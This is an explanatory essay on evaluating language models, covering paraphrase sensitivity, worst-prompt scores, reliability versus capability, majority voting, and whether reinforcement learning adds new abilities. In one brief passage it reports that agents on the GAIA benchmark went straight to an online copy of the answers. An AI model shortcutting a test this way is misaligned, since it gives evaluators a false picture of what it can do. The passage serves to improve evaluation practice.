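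### Separating wording from resampling

A model that answers two wordings of a question differently might also have given different answers to the same wording asked twice. To separate the effect of wording from random variation between samples, Faghih and colleagues gave four models about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, each in seven wordings, and drew five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7.

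They then compared five attempts spread over five wordings with five attempts at one wording. Spreading the attempts raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both changes were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right.

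As in the item with four wordings, the direction of these changes follows from the arithmetic whenever success probabilities differ between wordings and the single wording is a typical one. The experiment measured the size of the effect. An 11-point drop in the chance of five successes means that tests with one fixed prompt can considerably overstate how dependable a model will be for people who rephrase their requests.

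The same data give a rough estimate of how much variation comes from resampling and how much from wording. On TruthfulQA, two samples from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The chance that two pass-or-fail results differ is twice their variance, so resampling accounts for 38% (6.6/17.2) of the variation on a typical item and wording for the other 62%.

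Results can vary between runs even at temperature zero. When Faghih and colleagues repeated their GSM8K runs at that setting, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results for individual wordings changed. Because each problem has several wordings, this altered the measured success rate on 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems. Some of the GSM8K problems in the "under some" column would therefore have been there even if wording had no effect. To attribute failures to wording, an evaluator needs at least two samples of each wording.

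### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

If a paraphrase accidentally changes the question, a model can answer it sensibly and still be marked wrong. One such paraphrase among many barely changes an item's average score, but it can keep the item from counting as solved under every wording.

In the July paper, people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test. Even with agreement this high, many problems can have a faulty paraphrase. On GSM8K, agreement was 92.4% and each problem had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement meant a changed question and the faulty paraphrases were spread at random, about 47% of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

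The October paper used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, so GPT-4.1-mini no longer checked its own paraphrases. Agreement with people on GSM8K rose to 97.7%. By the same calculation, with six paraphrases per problem, about 13% of problems could still include a faulty paraphrase. This is an upper estimate, but it isn't small compared with the 19.7% of problems that the median model solved under only some wordings.

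The stricter checks seem to have changed the results. On GSM8K, the six Qwen3 models solved an average of 55% of the problems under every wording in the July paper and 71% in the October one. In July, their average accuracy was 5.4 points higher on the original wording than over all wordings, but in October the gap was only 2.1 points. Faghih and colleagues reported in July that stricter filtering left their conclusions unchanged, which is true of the general pattern but probably not of the size of the effect.

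However, the checks can't explain every difference between the papers, which also kept different questions and graded answers differently. On TruthfulQA, the same six models' share fell from 25% to 14%, even though people had already agreed with the checks 98% of the time in July.

How carefully paraphrases need to be checked depends on the score. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 90% of the automatic paraphrases were correct on one set of tasks and 84% on another. Removing the incorrect ones hardly changed how the models ranked on the maximum, average or combined score, except on one task with a faulty grading program. They conclude that manual checking is unnecessary. Their evidence supports this for ranking models on those three scores, but they didn't test the score on the worst wording or the share of items solved under every wording, and a single bad paraphrase can badly distort either.

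Indirect checks that paraphrases keep their meaning are weaker still. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower than on the original wording, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, although the rankings stayed nearly the same. The paper cites the average accuracy of 0.54 on both the first and fifth sets of paraphrases as evidence that they kept their meaning, but the averages would also match if both sets contained the same proportion of faulty questions. The lower scores could come from sensitivity to wording, memorisation of the original questions, or bad paraphrases, and Lunardi and colleagues say that manual checks are still needed.

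### Which wordings to include and how to weight them

An average over wordings depends on which ones the evaluator includes. In the example with four wordings, adding three near-copies of wording 4 would lower the average from 0.65 to 0.37. Faghih and colleagues' filter removes paraphrases that are too close to the original, but it doesn't compare paraphrases with one another, so near-copies could remain.

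Equal weights are a convenient default, but people use some wordings more often than others. If 40% of users chose wording 1, 40% wording 2, 19% wording 3 and 1% wording 4, the average user would succeed 91% of the time, instead of the 65% calculated with equal weights. Faghih and colleagues weight all wordings equally and suggest weighting by observed frequency as an extension. That requires records of real requests, and a company with such records could also draw its wordings directly from them. The scores for the best and worst wordings don't depend on the weights, so a wording that almost nobody uses can determine either score.

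Some evaluators remove wordings that don't work. In *Evalita-LLM*, Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten Italian-language tasks with several prompts each, and during development they discarded any prompt that none of their trial models understood well. This is a sensible way to find confusing instructions, but it makes models look less sensitive to wording than they are, and a later model that could understand the discarded prompts would get no credit. Evaluators who remove prompts this way should publish the rule and the number removed.

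If the aim is to estimate an average over all the ways people might phrase an item, adding wordings helps more than repeating samples of the same wording. With the variances from the example, 20 runs spread over four wordings give a standard error of 0.21 for that item's success rate, while 20 runs that each use a different wording give 0.11.

An evaluation can test several wordings without using more prompts if it covers fewer questions. Faghih and colleagues simulated this with two wordings of half the questions. On the four tests with at least 600 questions, their estimates of the average score, the chance of succeeding on at least one of two wordings, and the chance of succeeding on both were accurate to within five points at least 95% of the time for every model. The estimates were much less accurate on MATH-500, where only 53 questions were left.

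Agreement between a model's answers to different wordings is a poor substitute for correctness. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) defines consistency as the share of output pairs that agree across equivalent prompts, so, as with the earlier consistency scores, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time can get a perfect score. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79).

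### Whether to report the worst wording

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue that evaluators should report a model's score on the worst wording, because users can't be expected to find a good one. They took a set of everyday requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. A GPT-4 model compared each response with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's response was better. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2% on average over the 11 wordings, 54.9% with the best wording of each request, and 9.4% with the worst.

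These figures depend heavily on the number of wordings. Cao and colleagues recalculated them for every possible smaller selection:

| Wordings per request | Average of worst | Average of best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% | 16.3 points |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% | 33.6 points |
| 8 | 11.2% | 52.2% | 41.0 points |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% | 45.5 points |

The paper describes the scores as levelling off, but the last wording still increased the difference by more than a point. The worst score is therefore a lower bound only for the wordings tested, and other wordings could score lower. Like a peak score, it means little unless the number of attempts is reported.

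Some of the difference may also come from resampling, because this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of wording. Even if wording had no effect, the worst of 11 responses would still score well below the average. Cao and colleagues tried to predict which wording would be worst. The probability that the model assigned to the prompt didn't help. A small network trained on the model's internal states did little better than chance, and so did asking the model which of two prompts would work better. Resampling and the explanation Cao and colleagues give fit these results equally well.

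They also report that different models do badly on different wordings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the wordings identically. W was 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models, from which they conclude that models from the same family agree more. But when rankings are unrelated, W averages 1 divided by the number of models, which is 0.5 for two models and 0.14 for seven. After correcting for this, the average rank correlation between two models is only about 0.1 in both cases. Either each model has its own bad wordings, or the worst wording of a request is mostly the one that got an unlucky response. Taking several samples per wording would distinguish between these explanations.

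Making a model respond identically to every wording of a request can raise its worst score while lowering its average. Cao and colleagues did this by averaging the next-token probabilities over all 11 wordings. The worst score of Llama-2-70B-chat rose from 9.4% to 31.4%, slightly above its old average. Llama-2-13B-chat scored 17.3%, above its old worst score of 4.8% but well below its old average of 24.0%. An evaluator who reported only the score on the worst wording would count both changes as large improvements, although users of the smaller model would get worse responses on average.

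The score on the worst wording is worth reporting when users write their own requests and nobody checks the answers. The evaluator should average several samples of each wording before picking the worst, state how many wordings were tested, and read the lowest-scoring paraphrases to check that they still describe the same task. If one strange wording would determine the score, the share of wordings on which the model reaches a set success rate is a steadier measure.

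## Reading the gap as capability versus reliability

A gap between the best and average scores can mean that the model is able to do a task but does it unreliably, depending on the pattern of scores and what caused the failures.

### Four patterns and what they assume

| Best score | Average score | Failures | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Rare | The model can do the task and does so dependably |
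| High | Low | Mixed with successes | The model can do the task, but not dependably |
| Low | Low | Different each time | The model can't do the task |
| Low | Low | The same each time | Something specific stops the model |

A high best score and a high average are evidence of ability only if the test has no shortcut. GAIA, a test in which agents answer questions by browsing the web and reading files, had one. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes many cases where an agent went straight to an online copy of the answers. An agent that did this on every run would have a perfect best score and a perfect average, with no gap between them. The researchers have since blocked access to the common copies.

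A high best score with a low average usually suggests that the model can do the task but not reliably. That reading holds only if the successes are genuine and more frequent than guessing would explain, and if the failures come from the model. If a tool keeps crashing, those crashes account for part of the gap.

A low best score suggests that a model can't do a task only if the model had enough attempts and the task is possible as stated. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on jobs that involve calling a simulated web service, such as renewing an expired access token and then fetching a reading. Some tasks link up to 20 of these jobs. On 18 of the 226 linked tasks, every model failed all five of its attempts. A reference solution passes the grader on all 18, so the tasks are solvable. But the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions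 leave out, so the failures may be due to the instructions rather than the models.

If a model fails in the same way every time, its outputs may show why. On one 20-step task in the same test, 91 of the 95 attempts failed. In 90 of those, the agent made every change to the service that the grader required but then gave a final answer that the grader rejected. The scores alone would suggest that the models couldn't handle a workflow of that length, but most of the failures were in reporting the result. Pass-or-fail scores can't separate the last two rows of the table, so the evaluator has to read the outputs.

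### What it takes to have a capability

In a long-standing philosophical analysis of ability, people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. In a version adapted to machine-learning models, a model can do a task if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Here "model" means only the trained network, and the conditions include the prompt, the temperature and the method of choosing an output.

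Without the word "reliably" in the definition, a program that ignored its input and picked every token at random would count as able to do anything, because it would have some chance of producing any text. With enough attempts, its best score would reach 100%.

The phrase "some conditions" means that a model has the capability if it reliably succeeds with one prompt, even if it fails with another. Similarly, an antiques expert in a dark room still has the ability to spot forgeries.

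Requiring that the model attempt the task excludes answers that are correct by coincidence. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" may be adding, or it may be following an earlier instruction to answer 57 to every question. Evaluators can find out by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+".

One success in many attempts doesn't meet this definition, though the model might succeed reliably under other conditions. In a weaker sense of "can", a model can do anything it has done once. This sense is sometimes the one that matters. A correct proof is useful even if the model needed a thousand tries to find it. Some outputs are so dangerous that even one is unacceptable, and the definition allows the required reliability to vary with the capability.

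The definition can also distinguish two models with identical scores. Suppose one model refuses 80% of the time and succeeds on 95% of its attempts, while another always attempts the task and succeeds 19% of the time. Both have a mean of 0.19, a pass@5 of 0.65 and a gap of 46 points. Only the model that refuses has shown the capability, since it nearly always succeeds when it tries.

Wan and colleagues also ran a model whose provider's safety filter declined 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed, although those may have been easier than the rest. Counting the declined runs as failures would have given a mean of about 11%. They left the model out of their ranking.

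The definition has two weak points. Evaluators may not be able to tell from outputs alone whether a model was attempting the task or doing something else that happened to give the same result. And "reliably" has no fixed threshold, so two evaluators could look at the same reliability curve and disagree about whether the model has the capability.

### How a ceiling can make reliability look decisive

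*APIFlow-Bench* has 467 single and linked tasks in total. The table shows how far apart the 19 models were on each score.

| Score | Lowest model | Highest model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 85.4% | 92.3% | 6.9 points |
| Average | 68.5% | 89.0% | 20.5 points |
| Five successes in five | 42.2% | 86.1% | 43.9 points |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the ranking mostly reflects consistency. To estimate how much luck could contribute, they simulated 19 models with the same chance of passing a task five times out of five. The highest and lowest scores were typically about 7 points apart, so luck can't explain the observed difference of 44 points. The same calculation for the best of five, where scores are nearer 90%, gives about 5 points, so the models' best scores differed by hardly more than expected from luck alone.

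However, the test leaves little room for best scores to differ. The researchers included a single job only if a model from a weaker tier than the model that wrote it had solved it at least three times in ten, and they built the linked tasks from these jobs. No model solved 18 of the tasks, so no best score is above 96%.

A ceiling like this can produce the contrast by itself. Take two models that differ by 20 points on average and have the same success probability on every task:

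| Score | Easy test: 0.7 and 0.9 | Difference | Hard test: 0.1 and 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 99.8% and 100.0% | 0.2 points | 41.0% and 83.2% | 42 points |
| Average | 70% and 90% | 20 points | 10% and 30% | 20 points |
| Five successes in five | 16.8% and 59.0% | 42 points | 0.0% and 0.2% | 0.2 points |

The models seem equal in ability and very different in reliability on the easy test, but very different in ability and equal in reliability on the hard one. The contrast between 7 and 44 points therefore depends heavily on task difficulty, and a harder set could have reversed it.

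GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points below its average when a task counted only if all five attempts succeeded, while the leading models dropped only 1.8 to 3.8 points. That difference matters to anyone who connects an agent to live data, where a failed attempt may already have changed something. But like GPT-4o on *τ-bench*, GPT-5.4-mini was less erratic than its average suggests. It passed 42.2% of tasks all five times, whereas a model with the same average and an equal chance of success on every task would pass 15%.

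### When information arrives over several messages

Laban and Hayashi used the distinction between ability and reliability to study what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit. They split 600 complete instructions, such as word problems and specifications for functions, into short pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the tested models also received each complete instruction in one message. The study tested 15 models with ten runs per instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

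Average scores were 39% lower, in relative terms, when the models received the information in pieces. Aptitude, the score of a good run, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models lost some ability but mainly became less dependable. The exact split is doubtful because, as explained earlier, their measure of aptitude can miss a large fall in the success rate on pass-or-fail tasks.

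Two of their other results don't have this problem. GPT-4o averaged 93.0% on four tasks with complete instructions, 90.9% when the instructions were split into pieces but sent in a single message, and 59.1% when the pieces were sent one at a time. Adding a final message that restated all the pieces raised the average only to 76.6%, recovering about half of the loss. The model then had all the information in one place, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering its score. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer too early, guess the missing details, and then rely too much on their own wrong answers.

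Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with complete instructions. In conversations, about 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0, so random choices between tokens are not enough to explain the variation.

None of this shows that a model lost a capability in the sense defined above. The same models were tested on both versions, and each still did well on many of these tasks when given a complete instruction. The drop in aptitude means even their good conversations scored lower.

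Two studies from autumn 2026 used similar measures and found different splits between capability and reliability. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models find the cause of failures in cloud software, using 90 cases from public datasets. They ran each case three times. They defined aptitude as the share of cases solved at least once, and unreliability as the share solved in some runs but not all.

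*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) repeats the comparison between complete and piecemeal requests with 750 questions that require combining several facts. It tests ten models, with and without a retrieval system that searches a document collection for relevant passages. It runs each question five times and scores each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct one.

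| Study | Change | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi | Complete request to pieces | Down 16% | Up 112% |
| Handa and Azad, with retrieval | Complete request to pieces | Down 1.9 points | Up from 13.4 to 19.7 points |
| Handa and Azad, without retrieval | Complete request to pieces | Down 4.0 points | Almost unchanged |
| Bi and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol | Up 2 to 7 points | Down from 32–36 to 7–8 points |
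| Bi and colleagues | One call to many steps, with GPT-6 Luna | Up 10 to 11 points | Similar |

Bi and colleagues describe their last result as the opposite of what Laban and Hayashi found, because working over many turns raised aptitude instead of lowering reliability. But the results don't contradict each other, because the studies used turns differently. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user spread information that would have fitted in one message over several turns. In the cloud study, the model used its turns to look up data that it had not received in the single call.

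The stronger model's gain in reliability also reflects a ceiling on aptitude. With Luna, the two agents that worked over many steps already solved about 85% of cases at least once, so Sol could add at most about 15 points of aptitude. It could remove more than 30 points of unreliability. With 90 cases, a gain of 2 to 7 points is only two to six cases.

Handa and Azad's results with retrieval agree with those of Laban and Hayashi. The good runs hardly changed, while the 10th percentile, which represents the bad runs, fell by 8.2 points. Without retrieval, good and bad runs fell by about the same amount, which looks like a general loss of performance. It isn't clear why retrieval makes this difference, but one likely reason is that it adds another source of variation. The simulated user's wording of each piece varies (one clue took 11 forms in 15 conversations), and some retrieval systems are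 sensitive to wording. When Handa and Azad put all the pieces into one message, four systems that search with the text as written lost 7 to 12 points on average, compared with the original question. Three systems that first extract names or keywords lost only 1 to 3.

Retrieval explains only part of the difference. Even when retrieval returned every relevant passage in both versions of a conversation, answers were 11.6 points worse with the piecemeal request. An evaluator should therefore check what the model's tools returned on the good and bad runs before attributing unreliability to the model.

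### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two tests and found that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from *τ-bench*, after excluding *τ-bench* tasks with known errors. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is based on the agent's stated confidence. This score rose moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA.

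The latest version of Princeton University's tracker adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Progress in accuracy is hard to compare with progress in reliability, though, because the scores use different scales. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the least accurate agent has a reliability of 0.69, so reliability has much less room to rise. The two scores are also strongly correlated (0.92) across the 15 agents.

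The range is narrow partly because every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that doubled its accuracy in both settings would get the same score. Consistency also narrows the range, because an agent gets full marks for failing a task every time, so a weak agent can start with a high score.

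Predictability has the opposite problem. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is always certain of success gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so some of the measured gain in reliability may be a gain in accuracy.

Because of these objections, a flatter line on the overall score is weak evidence that reliability hasn't kept pace, though they don't show that it has. The separate results for GAIA are more informative, since the newer models were more accurate there but no more reliable, using the same reliability measure as before.

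Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that reliability becomes redundant once a model is capable enough. This has to be true near the top of the scale. The share of tasks that an agent passes five times in five is at least 1 minus five times its average failure rate, so an agent with a 99% average passes at least 95% of tasks all five times. At 80%, the highest accuracy on the tracker, the same formula gives a lower bound of zero. An agent with that average could pass anywhere from none to 80% of the tasks five times in five, so an evaluator has to measure that share directly.

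### Agents that are consistently wrong

The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, which covers only whether runs pass or fail. Two agents with accuracies of 66.5% and 71.1% score lower, at 0.69 and 0.71.

The weakest agent's two scores imply that it must have failed all five runs on more than half of the tasks, where running it again would rarely help. With five runs, a task with mixed results gets a consistency of at most 0.36. Because the agent's average consistency is 0.80, no more than 31% of tasks can have had mixed results. The agent can have succeeded every time on at most 16.7% of tasks, so it must have failed every time on the rest.

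Consistent failure does less harm if someone can predict it, because they can give those tasks to a person or another model. The agents' own confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they will fail. The tracker reports the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, and random guessing would give 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scores 0.54.

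A model that fails every time under one set of conditions may still succeed under another. When Bi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna a prepared package of evidence in a single call, it failed all three runs on 26% of the cases. When the model could query the data over many steps, it failed every run on only 14% to 16%, so at least some of the repeated failures came from the set-up.

One of their cases shows how a set-up can prevent success. A component called "inventory" had become unreachable, and the clearest sign was a line in the logs of another component, "cart", showing that its connections to "inventory" were refused. Agents that were free to read the logs found the cause, but an agent whose built-in procedure didn't include reading them blamed "cart". Repeating that procedure would probably not help, and the low best score would understate the ability of the model, which identified "inventory"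 in all three runs when its evidence package included the log line.

### Voting and checking as a test

If a gap really is unused ability, there should be some way to use it. The evaluator can draw several samples, select an answer by voting or checking, and see how much of the gap this closes:

share of gap closed = (score after selection − mean) / (peak − mean)

Majority voting works when the model's most common answer is correct. On a question with two possible answers, voting over nine samples raises the success rate of a model with p = 0.6 to 73%, and voting over 101 samples raises it to 98%. At p = 0.4, voting over nine samples lowers the success rate to 27%, because voting favors the model's most common answer, which in this case is wrong.

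When a question has more than two possible answers, the result of a vote across samples depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, ten attempts include it at least once 89% of the time. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.3, it will usually get more votes than the correct one, and drawing more samples makes that more likely.

If a vote across samples closes most of the gap, that is good evidence that the gap reflects unreliability. It means that the model tends to give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. The vote uses only the model's own outputs, and under the definition given earlier, how an output is chosen is one of the conditions. A model that reliably succeeds by voting therefore has the capability, provided its outputs are genuine attempts.

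If only a checker closes the gap, the model can produce the right answer but doesn't give it most often, and the best score is partly due to the checker. Even random guessing works with a perfect checker and enough attempts, so the evaluator should ask whether the model needs far fewer attempts than guessing would. The evaluator should also ask whether users will have the checker, since a programmer can run unit tests but nobody outside the evaluation has the answer key.

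If a model can pick out its own correct outputs without outside help, that is stronger evidence of capability. In the Codex experiment described earlier, choosing the sample with the highest mean token log-probability closed only 17% of the gap between the mean score and the best of 100 samples.

The cloud study allows a rough calculation for a recent model. Each success in three runs is a case's first, second or third, so adding up the successes gives

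3 × mean = share solved at least once + share solved at least twice + share solved three times

GPT-6 Luna running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 68.9% over three runs. It solved about 85% of cases at least once and about half of all cases in every run. The published ranges for these figures imply that it was right at least twice on between 65% and 76% of cases. A majority vote over the three runs would therefore score close to the average, and would narrow the gap between the average and the 85% by at most about half. Voting over more runs might do better, particularly if the wrong answers differ from one another, but three runs aren't enough to show that voting could recover the whole gap.

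Voting also has practical limits. Two essays or programs are rarely identical, so the evaluator needs a way to decide which ones agree. An agent that changes real records can't make nine attempts and then undo eight of them, although it could sample nine plans and vote before acting. If voting fails, the model may still have the ability, because a better prompt could make the right answer the most common one.

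### Comparing models with equal averages

The gap on a pass-or-fail item depends on the success probability, so two models' gaps may differ only because their averages differ. To compare reliability, an evaluator should therefore start with models whose averages are nearly equal.

Two agents on Princeton University's tracker have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%. Their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.67, which corresponds to gaps at k = 2 of about 14 and 10 points. Their accuracies are too close to explain the difference in gaps. The more consistent agent must be closer to Model B from the first section, with a sharper division between tasks it usually passes and tasks it usually fails.

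Models with nearly equal averages can also differ in reliability on graded work. In the piecemeal conversations with retrieval that Handa and Azad studied, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 44.0 and Gemma-4-31B averaged 43.6. Llama's good runs scored higher than Gemma's (54.3 against 51.2), but its bad runs scored lower (33.9 against 36.2). Gemma's average was only 0.7 points lower than with complete questions, but its unreliability almost doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0.

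If no two models have similar averages, the evaluator can give the weaker model easier items until the averages match. The evaluator should choose the items using one set of runs and compare the models using another, so that the weaker model's lucky runs don't count in its favour.

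## Whether rare successes show ability: the dispute over reinforcement learning

By the last section's definition, a capability requires reliable success under some conditions, so a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts hasn't shown one. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning makes a model reliable at what it could already do or teaches it something new.

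In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the model writes several solutions to each training problem. A program checks each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer or by running tests. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. GRPO, a common method, scores each solution by how far its reward is above or below the average for all the solutions to that problem. If they all fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight solutions per problem and a 1% chance that each one succeeds, this happens 92% of the time.

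### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024, and other models on programming and on mathematics with images. They drew up to 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on the hardest. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually scored higher. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples.

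The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's scores changed during GRPO training. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems, and Yue and colleagues kept 821 of them for testing.

| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
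| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 training steps, the model was nearly three times as accurate as the base model on Omni-MATH with one attempt, but scored 5.2 points lower with 256 attempts. But when Yue and colleagues compared six training methods at 256 attempts, all six scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, and three scored slightly higher on Omni-MATH.

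Yue and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning concentrates ability already present in the base model and loses some of it. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k.

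Yue and colleagues accept that a probability of success above zero is not enough to call an ability "already present". They rely on the base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more problems lost all their verified successes after training than gained a first one. Some did gain one, however, so the trained models' successes weren't simply a subset of the base models'.

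### Getting the same answers without training

If the ability is already in the base model, a better way of sampling might bring it out. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method that favours outputs with a high overall probability under the model. The method repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions.

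Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a model starts with "A" 45% of the time and then always finishes the same way, and starts with "B" 55% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings. The most likely output starts with "A". A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step, which cuts the share of outputs starting with "A" to 40%, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole outputs raises it to 57%.

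With one answer per question, this sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on the HumanEval programming exercises. It needed no training data or checker, but it needed extra computation for every answer.

The result supports Yue and colleagues' position more directly than a high pass@k does, because nobody has to pick out the correct answer afterwards. The definition of a capability includes how outputs are chosen, so on these tests the base models had much of the ability that training appeared to add. But the method finds only outputs that are already fairly likely under the base model, so it can't show that training never adds anything on harder problems.

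### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A right answer can come from bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues counted a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and used the ordinary pass@k formula. If a model answers a problem correctly in 8 of 1,024 attempts but reasons correctly in only 2 of those, its pass@256 on the problem falls from 90% to 44% with this stricter count.

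They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. When the reasoning was scored too, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised them. The lead was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

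Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 80% use flawed reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. A solution with correct reasoning earns 0.64 more than that on average, and one with flawed reasoning earns 0.16 less, so training favours correct reasoning. It still rewards any flawed solution that happens to end in the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

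This is a good objection to treating every rare right answer as evidence of ability. It is weaker evidence that training creates new reasoning, because training that only made rare correct reasoning more common would also produce a lead at every k up to 1,024. The AIME results also rest on 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Another language model judged the reasoning and had to reject incomplete arguments as well as wrong ones, which may have counted against a base model that skips steps.

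Yue and colleagues, as described earlier, read rare successes themselves and found valid reasoning behind most of them. The output they read came from a smaller model with different training, so both findings could be right.

### Training on problems the base model never solved

Other researchers have replied by looking for problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model called ProRL for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this extended what the model could do on letter puzzles, where the base model had performed poorly.

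Sun and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They built programming puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about sorting robots, and invented a new programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen any of them before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because it had no successes to reinforce.

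They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions only slightly, and it stayed below 1%. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply. The trained model eventually solved all 100 test problems.

The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success probability on these problems was almost certainly below 1 in 4,000. That makes it hard to argue that the model could already solve them. It did have some of the necessary skills, since partial credit only helps a model whose programs pass some of the test cases. On a harder family of puzzles, however, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

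Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) used pass@k to choose training problems in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find those a model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. In each round, a stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the weaker model learned from these solutions before ordinary GRPO training. After three rounds, five models' average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than their base models'. Ordinary training without this curriculum lowered it by 0.5 points.

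The base models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. Luck would move problems in both directions about equally often, so it can't explain most of the improvement.

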